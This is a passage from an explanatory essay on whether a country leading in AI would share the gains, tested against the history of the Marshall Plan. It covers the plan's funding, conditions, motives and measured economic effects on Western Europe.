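# Have leading powers shared their gains? The Marshall Plan, Atoms for Peace, COVID-19 vaccines and what they suggest about AI

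## The expectation that an AI leader would share, and how history can test it

Some people who want the United States, or a group of democracies, to lead in artificial intelligence (AI) expect the leader to share the gains with other countries. As evidence, they cite the Marshall Plan, through which the United States paid for part of Western Europe's recovery after the Second World War, and Atoms for Peace, through which it supplied civilian nuclear technology abroad from the 1950s. Their expectation is a claim about how leading powers use their lead. A leading power here means a state with a clear lead in a resource or technology that others need.

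Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an influential version, which he called an "entente strategy", in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in AI, even if only a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, building quickly and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to become militarily superior, and would offer AI's benefits to a growing circle of countries in return for their support, an arrangement Amodei called "a bit analogous to 'Atoms for Peace'". Under this strategy, even the adversaries would eventually be better off if they stopped competing and accepted the benefits.

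Amodei also gives a moral reason for sharing, separate from winning support. He compares income per head of about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa with about $75,000 in the United States, and writes that it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the rest. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI, but warns that success is not guaranteed. This proposal and hope amount to a forecast only if there is some reason to think that a coalition in that position would keep its side of the bargain. Supporters look for that reason in the historical cases.

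The moral duty would cover more countries than the bargain. A leader that shares in exchange for support has reason to share with countries whose support it values, while a duty would also extend to poor countries that no rival is courting. The 2025 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* gives a fairness argument for sharing widely: everyone bears some of the risk of AI development, so everyone should get some of the benefit. It adds that many international agreements, such as the Nagoya Protocol, look more like deals. Under that protocol, poorer countries can expect benefits in exchange for access to their genetic resources.

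Doubters expect a country that leads in AI to look after its own population first. The essay *The perpetual technological cage* says all humanity would then bear the risks of superhuman AI while the benefits went to the United States, China or both. The doubters' standard example is vaccine nationalism in the COVID-19 pandemic. *How can we prevent a resurgence of vaccine nationalism?* (Shao, 2025) describes how vaccine-producing countries, and rich countries that made none, competed for early doses for their own people, which made vaccines harder to get in low- and middle-income countries.

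The larger the gains from AI, the more it matters whether the leader shares them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that growth could plausibly reach tens of percent a year, and that within a decade at most the leaders' economies would far outstrip those behind. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 30% a year for ten years while the other grows by 3%, the faster one ends up about ten times as large. Some economists expect AI to have a modest effect, in which case the gains might spread mostly through ordinary trade and aid.

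The physicist Max Tegmark objects to seeking the lead at all. In *The Hopium Wars*, he argues that the United States and China would both lose a race, because either would probably build AI that nobody can control before anyone learns how to control it. The history of aid and technology transfer can't settle that, because it bears only on what a leader would do if it kept control of its technology.

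### What there is to share

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on very large amounts of data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Compute is the chips and data centres used to train and run models. Training with more compute generally produces a more capable model.

Compute is expensive, and a handful of companies control its supply. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives an estimate of $78 million for the compute behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and cites a projection of up to $1 billion for a single training run by 2027. Single companies control whole stages of the chip supply chain, with ASML making the lithography machines that print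 circuits and Nvidia designing advanced chips. Because the supply is concentrated, a few governments can grant or withhold access to compute.

The GovAI report defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. To cover older technologies too, the term can mean deliberate action by a state or firm that widens or speeds other countries' access to a technology's gains. Motive doesn't matter, so a government's gift counts even if it is meant to gain an advantage over a rival.

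Dennis and colleagues sort the possibilities by what changes hands:

- **Resources for building AI**: compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. Governments could pool compute, much as European states pool equipment for particle physics at CERN. Recipients could then build systems for their own languages and needs, though chips are of little use without engineers, and leading states have an obvious reason to hesitate before equipping a competitor.
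- **Access to finished systems**: an app, an interface on which local firms can build products, or an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Price is the obstacle here. In January 2025 a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average annual income per head in low-income countries.
- **Financial proceeds**: part of the profits from AI, or of the tax on them. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies pledge in advance to give away a share of any profits above a very high threshold. Cash is the most flexible thing to receive and probably the hardest to get voters or shareholders to part with. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7% of national income.

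The report also separates three motives. Some advocates want faster growth and better living standards in poorer countries. Others want technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology to suit its own needs. Leading states may have geopolitical aims: to strengthen alliances, get others to adopt safety standards, or win markets before a rival does.

These motives can conflict when the leader sets the terms of sharing. A leader seeking influence may require a recipient to use only its companies' cloud services, or forbid it to build a competing model. Such conditionality (requirements a recipient must meet to get or keep what is shared) would defeat the purpose for a country that wanted to be self-reliant. Dennis and colleagues also warn that a leader could break its promise to share. A country that had planned around the supply would then be worse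 off than if it had never been offered.

### Selling the technology, and sharing power over it

Technology also spreads through ordinary sales and copying, without any policy of sharing. This is called market diffusion. Amodei's example is the mobile phone, which spread quickly across sub-Saharan Africa through the market, with no need for philanthropy. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) distinguish this passive distribution from deliberate schemes.

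Dennis and colleagues concede that benefit sharing may be redundant if market diffusion is fast enough. By early 2025 people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using the leading paid models was falling. Moderate use of one of these paid models still cost about $18 a month, roughly 9% of monthly output per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Both processes widened access. Meta's decision to let anyone download its model was deliberate and so counts as benefit sharing, whereas price cuts made to win customers are part of market diffusion. Each historical case therefore raises the question of what other countries would have bought or copied anyway if the leading power had done nothing.

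Sharing benefits is also different from sharing power over a technology. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies, which they distinguish from any right to a say in how a technology is governed. One of their examples is the three-point seat belt, which Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented in 1959. Volvo let other manufacturers use the patent without paying royalties, and the belt has since saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. Drivers everywhere benefited without gaining a say in how Volvo was run.

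Gabriel and Kasirzadeh compare it with the obstetric forceps, which the Chamberlen family of London developed in the early 1600s and kept secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Jan Palfijn, a Flemish surgeon, published a similar device in 1723, and within a decade forceps were part of standard practice. The family's secrecy deprived mothers and children of the device for a century, and the market could not spread it because there was nothing on sale to copy.

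The gap between benefit and power may matter more with AI than it did with seat belts, because a provider can cut off a service it runs on its own computers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that countries relying on American or Chinese AI expose their economies and political systems to decisions made elsewhere. Ito's *Access not ownership key to AI sovereignty outside US* (2026) points to the US government's sudden decision in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to some of Anthropic's most advanced models.

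Wiaterek and Snoeij judge past benefit sharing by its effect on power, and find that it has rarely reduced imbalances. They write that poorer countries have usually failed to get pandemic products and other benefits in return for their genetic resources, and still lag in the use of space despite United Nations language about space benefiting all humankind. They give no figures, and their standard is demanding, since a programme could feed or vaccinate millions without changing the ranking of states. The expectation that an AI leader would share concerns benefits, so it is fairer to test it by whether others benefited and to treat power as a separate question.

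### Six measures

Almost every leading power has shared something with somebody, so asking only whether one did is too blunt. It is more useful to ask how much it shared, with whom, on what terms, how soon, for how long, and what it gave up to do so.

Suppose, for example, that a rich country develops a cheap desalination plant while a billion people abroad lack safe water. It gives $10 billion worth of these plants to four of its allies.

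| Measure | The invented gift |
|---|---|
| How much | $10 billion, or $250 for each person it reaches |
| To whom | Four allies with 40 million people, 4% of those in need |
| On what terms | The allies must buy replacement filters from the giver's companies and refuse plants from its rival |
| How soon | Three years after the giver's own towns got theirs |
| At what cost to the giver | $2.5 billion a year, or 0.05% of a $5 trillion economy |
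| For how long | Four years, until the rival leaves the market |

The giver's foreign minister could truthfully announce a $10 billion gift, and it would be a very good one for 40 million people. But 96% of those in need got nothing, the allies swapped one dependence for another, and the giving stopped once it no longer served a strategic purpose. The sharing of the seat belt was almost the opposite. Little or no money changed hands, Volvo gave up only royalties, and any carmaker could use the design permanently, though it did nothing for people without cars.

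Adding the six answers into one score would hide most of this, including which answers matter to whom. Someone waiting for water or vaccine cares about how many people the sharing reaches and how soon. Someone trying to predict a future leader should look harder at how much the state gave up and how long it kept sharing, because a state that gave away what it could easily spare has shown little about what it would do when sharing required a sacrifice. An AI leader could lose part of its lead if what it shares helps a competitor catch up.

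### Why these cases, and what would count

Atoms for Peace is the usual comparison because nuclear technology, like AI, has both civilian and military uses. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that writers use nuclear history as a precedent for a technology that upset strategic thinking amid worldwide risk. Cullen O'Keefe named his plan for AI "Chips for Peace" after Atoms for Peace. The Marshall Plan is the standard example of generosity by a leading power. It moved money and goods, so it is the closest of the three to sharing financial proceeds. COVID-19 vaccines are the most recent case and in one respect the hardest test, because the countries that had them needed them at the same time as everyone else. A shortage of compute could put AI's leaders in a similar position.

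These cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample. People remember the Marshall Plan because it was unusual. The United States also launched both the Marshall Plan and Atoms for Peace early in the Cold War, so the two are not really independent tests. Shorter cases from the following decades, including satellites and HIV drugs, widen the sample a little.

History would support the expectation that an AI leader would share if leading powers gave a lot, helped countries well beyond their allies, acted while the need was urgent, made sacrifices to do so, and kept giving when it no longer served their interests. It would weaken that expectation if they gave mostly to allies, waited until they had a surplus, or stopped once they had what they wanted. Rapid spread through the market would benefit the recipients, but it would not be evidence that a leader was willing to share.

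A mixed result could be just as informative, particularly if it showed that sharing depends on rivalry. According to an article in War on the Rocks (2018), US officials hoped that Atoms for Peace would strengthen bonds with allies and help win nonaligned countries over from the Soviet Union, but these strategic reasons for nuclear exports became much weaker when the Cold War ended. Amodei's plan is meant to end with the adversaries giving up the competition. If leading powers share mainly because a rival is competing with them for other countries' support, his coalition would have a much weaker reason to share after its adversaries gave up than before.

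## The Marshall Plan, 1947 to 1952: what was given, to whom and why

In 1947, two years after the Second World War, Western Europe was running out of dollars. It needed food, fuel and machinery that only the United States could supply in quantity, and American sellers wanted payment in dollars. American Heritage explains that Europe could not earn those dollars without rebuilding its economy, and could not afford the imports it needed to rebuild. The Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan*, a history prepared for the US Congress, puts the 1947 shortfall in gold and dollars at more than $8 billion. European governments had so far paid for the recovery by running down stocks and foreign assets, and could not keep doing this for much longer.

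The shortage was also a political danger. Communist parties were large in France and Italy, and US officials feared that further hardship would bring them to power. William Clayton, the State Department's senior economic official, came back from Europe in May warning of "economic, social and political disintegration". The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Announcement of the Marshall Plan* adds that Americans stood to lose export markets, which might have pushed the US economy into recession.

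### Marshall's offer and Europe's request

In a speech at Harvard on 5 June 1947, Secretary of State George Marshall offered American support for a recovery programme if European countries drew one up together. Harvard Magazine points out that he gave no amount or duration and never mentioned communism. According to the text published as the George C. Marshall Foundation's *The Speech*, he said American policy was "not against any country or doctrine but against hunger, poverty, desperation and chaos". He also warned that a government trying to block other countries' recovery could expect no help.

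Sixteen countries met in Paris on 12 July and set up a committee to work out what they needed. It estimated that they would be about $29 billion short of dollars over four years, and in September it asked the United States for $19 billion. US officials influenced the request more than Marshall's speech had suggested they would. They had seen a draft and feared that the request would be a shopping list, so the State Department made its approval conditional on firm production targets, steps to stabilise currencies, lower trade barriers and a permanent joint organisation. The final report included all of these.

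### The Soviet refusal

Marshall's invitation excluded no European country, and Britain and France brought the Soviet Union into early talks in Paris. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, rejected the proposals on 2 July. Romania then turned down its invitation despite British and French efforts to reassure it, according to the Wilson Center's *Romania and the Marshall Plan*. Czechoslovakia had accepted but withdrew after Stalin received its delegation in Moscow on 9 July. Kaplan and Mastný have published the minutes of that meeting with commentary.

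The Soviet government objected that participating countries would have to reveal their national economic plans, and that the Americans only wanted to export more. Andrei Vyshinsky, its delegate at the United Nations, argued in the General Assembly that the plan would put Europe under American economic and political control and split it into two camps. These objections about sovereignty had some basis, since participants later had to hand over economic information and get American approval for some of their spending.

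Historians still disagree about whether the refusal was avoidable. Cox and Kennedy-Pipe argue in *Tragedy of American Diplomacy* that a more accommodating Western approach in Paris might have prevented the division of Europe. Critics reply that the two ignore the dispute over Germany and offer no new evidence from Soviet archives. The Soviet bloc missed out partly because of Stalin's choice, so its absence isn't simply a case of a leading power refusing to share. But the offer suited market economies much better than centrally planned ones, and it is hard to imagine Congress voting billions for Soviet recovery in 1948.

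### Winning over Congress and the public

Even aid for friendly countries was hard to win support for. The United States had already provided Europe with about $11 billion in relief since the war, and Americans wanted tax cuts and higher pay. Truman, a Democrat, faced a Republican Congress with an election approaching. Some members called the plan "a socialist blueprint" and "money down a rat hole", and opponents put its cost at $129 per person.

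The administration responded by involving Congress from the start. Three committees studied Europe's needs, America's resources and the likely effect on American prices. The best known, under Commerce Secretary Averell Harriman, included many industrialists, which made it harder to call the plan socialist. It concluded that the plan would be good for American business. By the autumn of 1947 more than 200 members of Congress had toured Europe. Arthur Vandenberg, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and a former isolationist, steered the bill through the Senate.

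Outside Washington, former Secretary of War Henry Stimson chaired a Citizens' Committee for the Marshall Plan, whose more than 300 prominent members lobbied, wrote articles and circulated petitions. In early autumn only half of Americans had heard of the plan, and many of those opposed it. By December two-thirds had heard of it and 17% were opposed. The Congressional Research Service credits the publicity campaign for the change, though conditions in Europe were also getting worse. In December Congress also approved $522 million in emergency aid to get France, Italy and Austria through the winter.

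In February 1948, communists seized power in Czechoslovakia. Jan Masaryk, its foreign minister and a prominent democrat, died on 10 March in circumstances that many in the West found suspicious. A senator paid tribute to him in the Congressional Record (1948). Three days after Masaryk's death, the Senate passed the bill by 69 votes to 17. The House followed on 31 March by 329 to 74, and Truman signed it on 3 April.

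In his signing statement, Truman called the law "America's answer to the challenge facing the free world today" (Truman Library Institute, *From the Desk of Harry S. Truman*, 2017). Marshall had avoided such language ten months earlier. No one can know whether the bill would have passed without the coup, but the margins were wide, and most of the country's large business, farm and religious groups had come to support the plan.

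### How much, and to which countries

The plan provided about $13.3 billion, or 70% of what the Europeans had asked for. More than 90% was in grants. US officials kept loans small because repayments would have used up Europe's scarce dollars. Historians' totals range from $10.3 billion to $13.6 billion, depending on the dates and related programmes they include. The figures below come from the US Agency for International Development, as reported by the Congressional Research Service.

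| Recipient | Aid, April 1948 to June 1952 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $3,190 million | 24% |
| France | $2,714 million | 20% |
| Italy | $1,509 million | 11% |
| West Germany | $1,391 million | 10% |
| Netherlands | $1,084 million | 8% |
| Greece | $707 million | 5% |
| Austria | $678 million | 5% |
| Nine other countries and regional projects | $2,055 million | 15% |

More than a quarter of the money went to West Germany, Italy and Austria, which had fought against the Allies or been part of Nazi Germany. Some went to countries that had stayed neutral for all or most of the war, such as Sweden, Ireland, Portugal and Turkey. So the United States was not simply rewarding its wartime allies.

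The burden on the United States was heaviest at the start. The Economic Cooperation Administration (ECA), the new US agency that ran the plan, had $6.2 billion for its first fifteen months. That was a yearly rate of about $5 billion, or 1.8% of US gross domestic product, which was about $274 billion in 1948 according to official figures. The share fell to 1.4% in the year to June 1950, when the ECA had $4.1 billion, and to 0.7% the following year, when it had $2.3 billion and the economy had grown. The average over the whole period was about 1.3% a year, nearly twice today's United Nations aid target.

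### From an American seller to a French power station

Very little of this reached Europe as cash. Under the *Foreign Assistance Act of 1948*, the ECA paid for particular goods and used private traders wherever it could. Suppose a French textile mill needs $100,000 worth of American cotton:

1. France includes cotton in its programme for the year. The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC), the body that participating countries set up to coordinate the plan, recommends how to divide that year's aid, and the ECA approves the French purchases.
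2. The ECA issues a letter of commitment, a binding promise that the US government will cover the bill.
3. The mill orders the cotton from a merchant in Texas in the usual way. The merchant ships it, presents the contract and invoice, and collects $100,000.
4. The mill pays the French government for the cotton in francs.
5. The French government puts francs worth $100,000 into a special account, its counterpart fund.
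6. France spends most of the fund at home, perhaps on a power station, once the ECA has approved the project. Up to 5% of it, or $5,000 worth of francs, can go to American purposes.

The mill paid for its cotton, so it received no gift. At American taxpayers' expense, France as a whole got cotton without spending any dollars, and its government had francs to invest.

By the end of 1951 the counterpart funds had received the equivalent of about $8.6 billion. Governments had earmarked about $4.8 billion for investment, with the largest share for electricity, transport and communications, and had used $2 billion to reduce debt. France accounted for half of the money that went into production. Britain returned its funds to the treasury because officials thought spending them would add to inflation.

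### The terms

Each country had to sign an agreement with the United States, promising to raise production, stabilise its currency, balance its budget as soon as it could and help lower trade barriers. It also had to publish reports on its use of the aid at least every three months. The ECA could stop aid to a country that broke its agreement. It threatened to do this to Italy, and in April 1950 it withheld aid from Greece to force changes in domestic policy.

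American control was strongest where a government wanted to spend its counterpart fund on new projects. It was much weaker in Britain, which used its fund mainly to pay down debt. The ECA also had little success getting governments to give up control of their exchange rates. The aid was small compared with the recipients' own resources.

Other terms served American interests more directly:

- **Raw materials.** Countries had to agree to supply materials that the United States lacked, on reasonable terms, and to negotiate access for American investors. The 5% of counterpart funds set aside for American purposes covered the ECA's local expenses and the purchase or development of scarce materials. By August 1951 the ECA had committed more than $160 million to these uses, including nickel in New Caledonia, a French territory, and bauxite in Jamaica, then a British colony.
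- **Shipping and farming.** American ships had to carry at least half the tonnage bought in the United States, if they were available at market rates. At least a quarter of the wheat given had to be in the form of flour, which gave work to American mills. The ECA generally had to buy surplus farm products in the United States.
- **Trade with the Soviet bloc.** The ECA had to refuse, as far as practicable, to deliver materials for making goods that the recipient would sell to a non-participating European country, if the United States would have barred the export of those goods on security grounds. If supplies of something were too short to meet participants' needs, American firms could not normally export it to the rest of Europe either.

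Congress also limited its commitment. It stated in the law that no one was promised specific aid, authorised money for only one year at a time, and required the ECA to stop aid to any country if changed conditions meant that helping it no longer served the US national interest. Governments that had planned around American supplies therefore had no guarantee that the supplies would continue.

### Why the United States paid

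The administration argued that the plan would prevent war, relieve suffering, encourage a united Europe and open markets for American goods. According to the Congressional Research Service, it found the communist threat to be its most persuasive argument. Since officials were trying to win votes for the plan, how the United States spent the money is probably a better guide to their motives than what they said.

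William Appleman Williams and the revisionist historians who followed him in the 1960s gave more weight to economic expansion, arguing that the United States needed open foreign markets to keep its own economy prosperous. Good evidence supports this view. Clayton worried about exports, and European buyers spent an estimated 70% of the ECA's dollars in the United States. *United States Support for European Recovery*, an official case for the plan in the George C. Marshall Foundation's collection, warned that the American economy would suffer if world trade did not revive.

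But some of what the ECA did makes little sense as export promotion. It gave countries dollars to buy goods from each other, even when the same goods were available in the United States. By the end of 1949 it had authorised more than $167 million for European steel mills, most of them using an advanced rolling process that was still rare in Europe. It also helped Europeans rebuild merchant fleets that would compete with American ones. Staff of the congressional committee overseeing the plan said openly that it would require sacrifices from American farming and industry.

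Benn Steil's *The Marshall Plan: Dawn of the Cold War* (2018) emphasizes strategy above other motives. In Steil's account, American officials hoped that economic recovery would let Western Europe resist Soviet pressure without a large American army. Stalin saw the plan as a threat to his hold on Eastern Europe and tightened his control there, and the United States eventually gave Western Europe a military guarantee through NATO. Revisionists and Steil agree that the plan served American interests but differ over which mattered most.

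Containment explains more of the ECA's choices than exports do. In December 1950, Congress even directed $50 million of the plan's money to relief in Yugoslavia, a communist state that had broken with Stalin two years earlier. Relief was a real purpose too, and food, animal feed and fertiliser made up about half of the early shipments. But relief cannot explain why the United States did so much less for poorer people elsewhere.

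### Latin America, Asia and Africa

Latin American governments had hoped for a Marshall Plan of their own. When a reporter asked Truman about this on 14 August 1947, he replied that the hemisphere had always had one, "known as the Monroe Doctrine", according to the Truman Library transcript (1947). The doctrine, a century-old policy of keeping European powers out of the Americas, provided no money.

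Truman's *Address Before the Rio de Janeiro Inter-American Conference* (1947) gave a fuller answer three weeks later. Europe urgently needed to repair war damage, he said, while the Americas had escaped destruction and needed long-term development, in which private citizens and groups would play a much greater role. The distinction was reasonable, because Europe already had skilled workers and modern industries, so a shipment of fuel or spare parts could raise output quickly. But it also gave countries that had always been poor a weaker claim to aid than richer countries with recent war damage.

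The United States even wanted Latin America to contribute. The 1948 law required the president to encourage every country in the Western Hemisphere to help Europe. Time magazine reported that Latin America would gain mainly indirectly, because Europeans would spend some of their American dollars on its goods.

Marshall addressed the matter at a conference of American states in Bogotá, which opened on 30 March 1948. He asked the delegates to support European recovery and gave them little hope of US government aid, according to *Latin America Asked To Help European Aid* (1948), a Reuters report in the *Chronicle (Levin)*, a New Zealand newspaper. He offered American backing for World Bank loans, more lending by the US government's Export-Import Bank, and lower taxes on American investment abroad. The Argentine foreign minister, Juan Bramuglia, answered that the region must not go back to merely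 supplying raw materials. Truman signed the Marshall Plan into law two days after Marshall spoke.

During the conference Truman asked Congress to let the Export-Import Bank lend another $500 million. The confidential report of the United States Delegation (1948) says Latin American delegates greeted the news with "complete silence and apparent indifference", and suggests that the sum may have seemed small beside what Congress was approving for Europe. The money was for loans, and it was less than a tenth of the $5.3 billion Congress had authorised for the European plan's first year. A year later officials were still discussing an increase in the bank's capital, according to a State Department memorandum at the Truman Library (1949). The United States also declined to ratify the economic agreement from Bogotá, according to a section title in the State Department's published records.

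In 1960 a US delegation returned to Bogotá with a new offer of $500 million in aid. By then Fidel Castro had taken power in Cuba, and Time described the meeting as opening amid unrest he had incited. The timing suggests that rivalry made the United States more willing to give, as it had in Europe.

In January 1949 Truman announced what became the Point Four programme, which would share American scientific and industrial knowledge with "underdeveloped areas" and encourage private investment there. The Time article *Good Partners* said Latin Americans would get no handouts "on the Marshall Plan scale". Congress authorised about $35 million for Point Four's first year, when the ECA had more than sixty times as much for Europe.

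Asia got more than Africa did. The 1948 law had a separate part for China, including a programme for rural reconstruction, and the United States paid for relief in occupied Japan. In the year to June 1951 it moved $100 million of Marshall Plan money to India and $75 million to a programme for the Far East. Most of Africa was still under European rule. The law counted colonies as part of the participating countries, so colonies could receive aid, but only through the governments that ruled them. Some Americans objected at the time that the plan would help Europe hold on to its empires.

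### The plan on the six measures

Congress had meant the plan to shrink each year and end in June 1952, but the Korean War changed its purpose before then. In September 1950 the ECA told European governments that a growing share of aid would go to rearmament. It suspended aid to Britain that December, and Ireland, Sweden and Portugal left the programme in the following months. A new Mutual Security Agency took over around the end of 1951 and continued aid in smaller amounts, with more of it for defence. In 1952–53 France still received $525 million, half of it for military purposes.

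The United States kept giving after Western Europe's economies had begun to recover, but the Soviet threat remained and increasingly determined what the aid was for. The plan shows a leading power accepting a substantial cost and helping to modernise industries that would compete with its own, but we can't tell from it how long the United States would have kept giving without a rival.

| Measure | The Marshall Plan |
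|---|---|
| How much | About $13.3 billion, more than 90% of it in grants |
| To whom | 16 countries, almost all in Western and southern Europe, including former enemies; far less for poorer regions |
| On what terms | Economic reforms, American approval of many local projects, access to raw materials, and limits on trade with the Soviet bloc |
| How soon | Ten months from Marshall's speech to the law; nearly three years after the war in Europe ended, though $11 billion in other aid came first |
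| At what cost to the giver | 1.8% of US GDP a year at first, falling to 0.7%, plus stronger foreign competition |
| For how long | About four years, with a shift towards military aid from late 1950 |

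## What the Marshall Plan did for Europe's economies

Western Europe grew quickly during the Marshall Plan and for two decades afterwards, and early writers gave the plan much of the credit. In 1970, Richard Mayne called the aid "a precondition of all later affluence and economic miracles" (quoted in Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2023, *Reconstruction Aid, Public Infrastructure, and Economic Development*). Other accounts described American supplies reopening idle factories. One bicycle firm had local currency but no dollars to buy ball bearings, and $1,200 of aid saved it from closing.

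In 1984 the economic historian Alan Milward argued in *The Reconstruction of Western Europe* that recovery was well under way before the aid arrived, and that the aid had only a small direct effect on growth. He also thought the United States had been unable to rebuild Europe to its own design. Economists have mostly accepted that the direct effect was small, but they still disagree about how much the plan achieved by changing what European governments did.

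### Why the money can't explain the boom

*The Marshall Plan: Economic Effects and Implications for Eastern Europe and the Former USSR* (Eichengreen and Uzan, 1992) reports that industrial output in the participating countries rose by 55% between 1947 and 1951. But growth did not speed up when the aid began. European output rose by 15% from 1946 to 1947, by 16% the next year and by 14% the year after. The countries that received the most aid also did not always grow the fastest. The Netherlands received far more than West Germany relative to the size of its economy, yet West Germany grew much faster. This comparison is rough because countries with larger trade deficits received more aid, which could hide some of the aid's benefit.

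The size of the aid is a better reason for doubt. It averaged about 2.5% of the recipients' national income and could have paid for at most a fifth of their investment. Crafts (2011), in *The Marshall Plan: A Reality Check*, uses a standard formula to work out how much growth such a sum could buy. Take a country that produces $100 billion a year and has $200 billion worth of capital, meaning buildings, machines and roads:

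1. It receives $2.5 billion of aid in a year and puts all of it into new capital.
2. Its capital is then 1.25% larger than it would have been.
3. By the usual rule of thumb, 1% more capital raises output by about 0.35%, so the country produces about 0.44% more.

Four years of this would add less than 2% to output. From 1953 to 1973, Western European economies grew by 4.8% every year.

Even that small gain assumes that every dollar was invested, but only about a sixth of Marshall money bought machinery, vehicles and similar goods. Aid that paid for food freed some of the recipients' own money for investment, and Eichengreen and Uzan estimate that each dollar of aid raised investment by 35 to 40 cents. They also find that this investment was unusually productive, which brings their estimate of the plan's effect on growth to between 0.3 and 0.5 percentage points a year. *The Marshall Plan: History's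 Most Successful Structural Adjustment Program* (De Long and Eichengreen, 1991) puts the gain at about 2% of national income after four years.

The aid might have mattered more by relieving particular shortages. De Long and Eichengreen test this idea on coal, the worst shortage. The United States supplied about 7% of Western Europe's coal. If half the economy ran on coal and nobody could find a substitute, losing that 7% would have cut output by about 3%. A more detailed calculation for Italy gives 3.2%. Both figures are probably too high, since firms would have found ways to use less coal and governments could have imported fewer consumer goods to pay for more coal.

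These estimates cover only output and leave out what the food was worth to the people who ate it. In 1946 United Nations experts estimated that more than 140 million Europeans were getting under 2,000 calories a day, and another 100 million under 1,500.

### Getting goods back on the market

Eichengreen and Uzan think the plan helped mainly in a different way. In 1947 several European governments were holding prices down by law while printing money to cover their deficits. A French farmer who sold wheat got francs that might soon lose their value, and there was little in the shops to spend them on, so it made more sense to feed the wheat to cattle. Factories hoarded stock for similar reasons. Marshall had described the farmers' side of this problem in his Harvard speech.

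To end the hoarding, governments had to free prices and balance their budgets, so somebody had to accept lower wages, higher taxes or smaller benefits. Each group held out, hoping another would give way first. Aid made the sacrifice smaller. If the groups' demands added up to 105% of what a country produced, aid worth 2.5% of output would cover half the gap.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. After the plan's announcement, food became cheaper relative to other goods in France and Italy, even though there was no sign of news about a better harvest. Italian firms added 9 billion lire to their inventories in 1947, then sold off 1 billion in 1948. But Italian politics had begun to shift before Marshall's speech in June 1947. The Communists lost their place in government that May, and the new government then imposed austerity.

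The statistical evidence is harder to interpret. Eichengreen and Uzan's estimates of how much aid raised growth become much larger when they include effects beyond investment, imports and public spending. For example, aid worth 7% of Austria's output appears to have raised its growth by 7 percentage points in a year. The extra effect is growth that their other variables don't explain, estimated from a small group of countries over a few years. Freer prices and calmer politics are plausible causes, but the estimates don't show whether either was responsible.

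### Did the conditions push Europe towards markets?

De Long and Eichengreen put more weight on the conditions attached to the aid. They compare Western Europe with Argentina, which in 1950 was still as rich as any large country in continental Europe. Argentina controlled imports and held down farm prices to protect urban workers, and by 1960 it was poorer than Italy and had less than two-thirds of France's income per head. They argue that Western Europe, with its wartime controls and strong Communist parties, could easily have gone the same way, and that American pressure was decisive in preventing this.

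In 1948, for example, the United States reportedly refused to release France's counterpart funds until a new government promised to keep working towards a balanced budget. French officials were furious, but they raised taxes. West Germany had to wait for some of its funds until its national railway cut its spending.

Crafts thinks the United States had less leverage than this suggests, because it wanted moderate governments in France and Italy to survive and so could hardly refuse them money for long. De Long and Eichengreen describe American pressure on Britain to slow the nationalisation of industry, but Crafts reports no serious attempt to prevent it. Spain, which was outside the plan, opened its economy in 1959 with help from the International Monetary Fund, and its annual growth rate rose by almost one percentage point. Other countries might therefore have adopted similar policies without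 Marshall aid, but later.

The plan's conditions probably sped up changes that many European governments already wanted. Nobody has a good estimate of how much sooner those changes happened as a result, and most of the disagreement about the plan's value is over this question.

### Who gained from the conditions

Recipients benefited most clearly from the pressure to trade with each other. After the war, a Belgian exporter might earn French francs that no Danish supplier would accept. Trade between any two countries therefore had to balance, which limited it to what the weaker exporter could sell. The European Payments Union, which Marshall Plan countries joined in 1950, let members use a surplus with one country to offset a deficit with another, and gave short-term credit to members with an overall deficit. The United States contributed about $350 million. By 1958, trade within Europe was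 2.3 times its 1950 level.

Crafts cites an estimate that economic integration had raised European incomes by nearly 20% by the mid-1970s. The plan can account for only part of this gain, because much of the integration came later and some would have happened anyway. But even a small part of it would exceed the direct effect of the aid.

Other conditions mainly helped American businesses. About 7% of the money paid for transport on American ships when cheaper ones were available. Recipients lost only the difference in price, and this condition helped win the support of American unions, without which there might have been less aid. Tobacco made up 4% of shipments, which helped American farmers more than European industry.

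The conditions also hurt some people within the recipient countries, though the economy as a whole may have gained. French real wages fell until 1950 as unemployment rose, and Italian unemployment rose sharply under austerity. Eichengreen and Uzan say that workers and the left bore much of the burden of stabilisation.

On balance, the conditions that changed economic policy seem to have helped the recipients, while the conditions on what they bought or how they shipped it cost them a modest amount. The two sides' interests largely overlapped because the United States wanted Western Europe to be strong. A leading power that wanted its recipients to stay dependent would have much less reason to choose helpful terms.

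### Roads and railways in Italy

Comparing only a dozen or so countries provides limited evidence of the plan's effects. Bianchi and Giorcelli instead compare provinces within Italy, which all had the same national government and economic policy. They collected records of all 14,912 reconstruction projects that the plan financed there. Transport projects made up about half of the total value.

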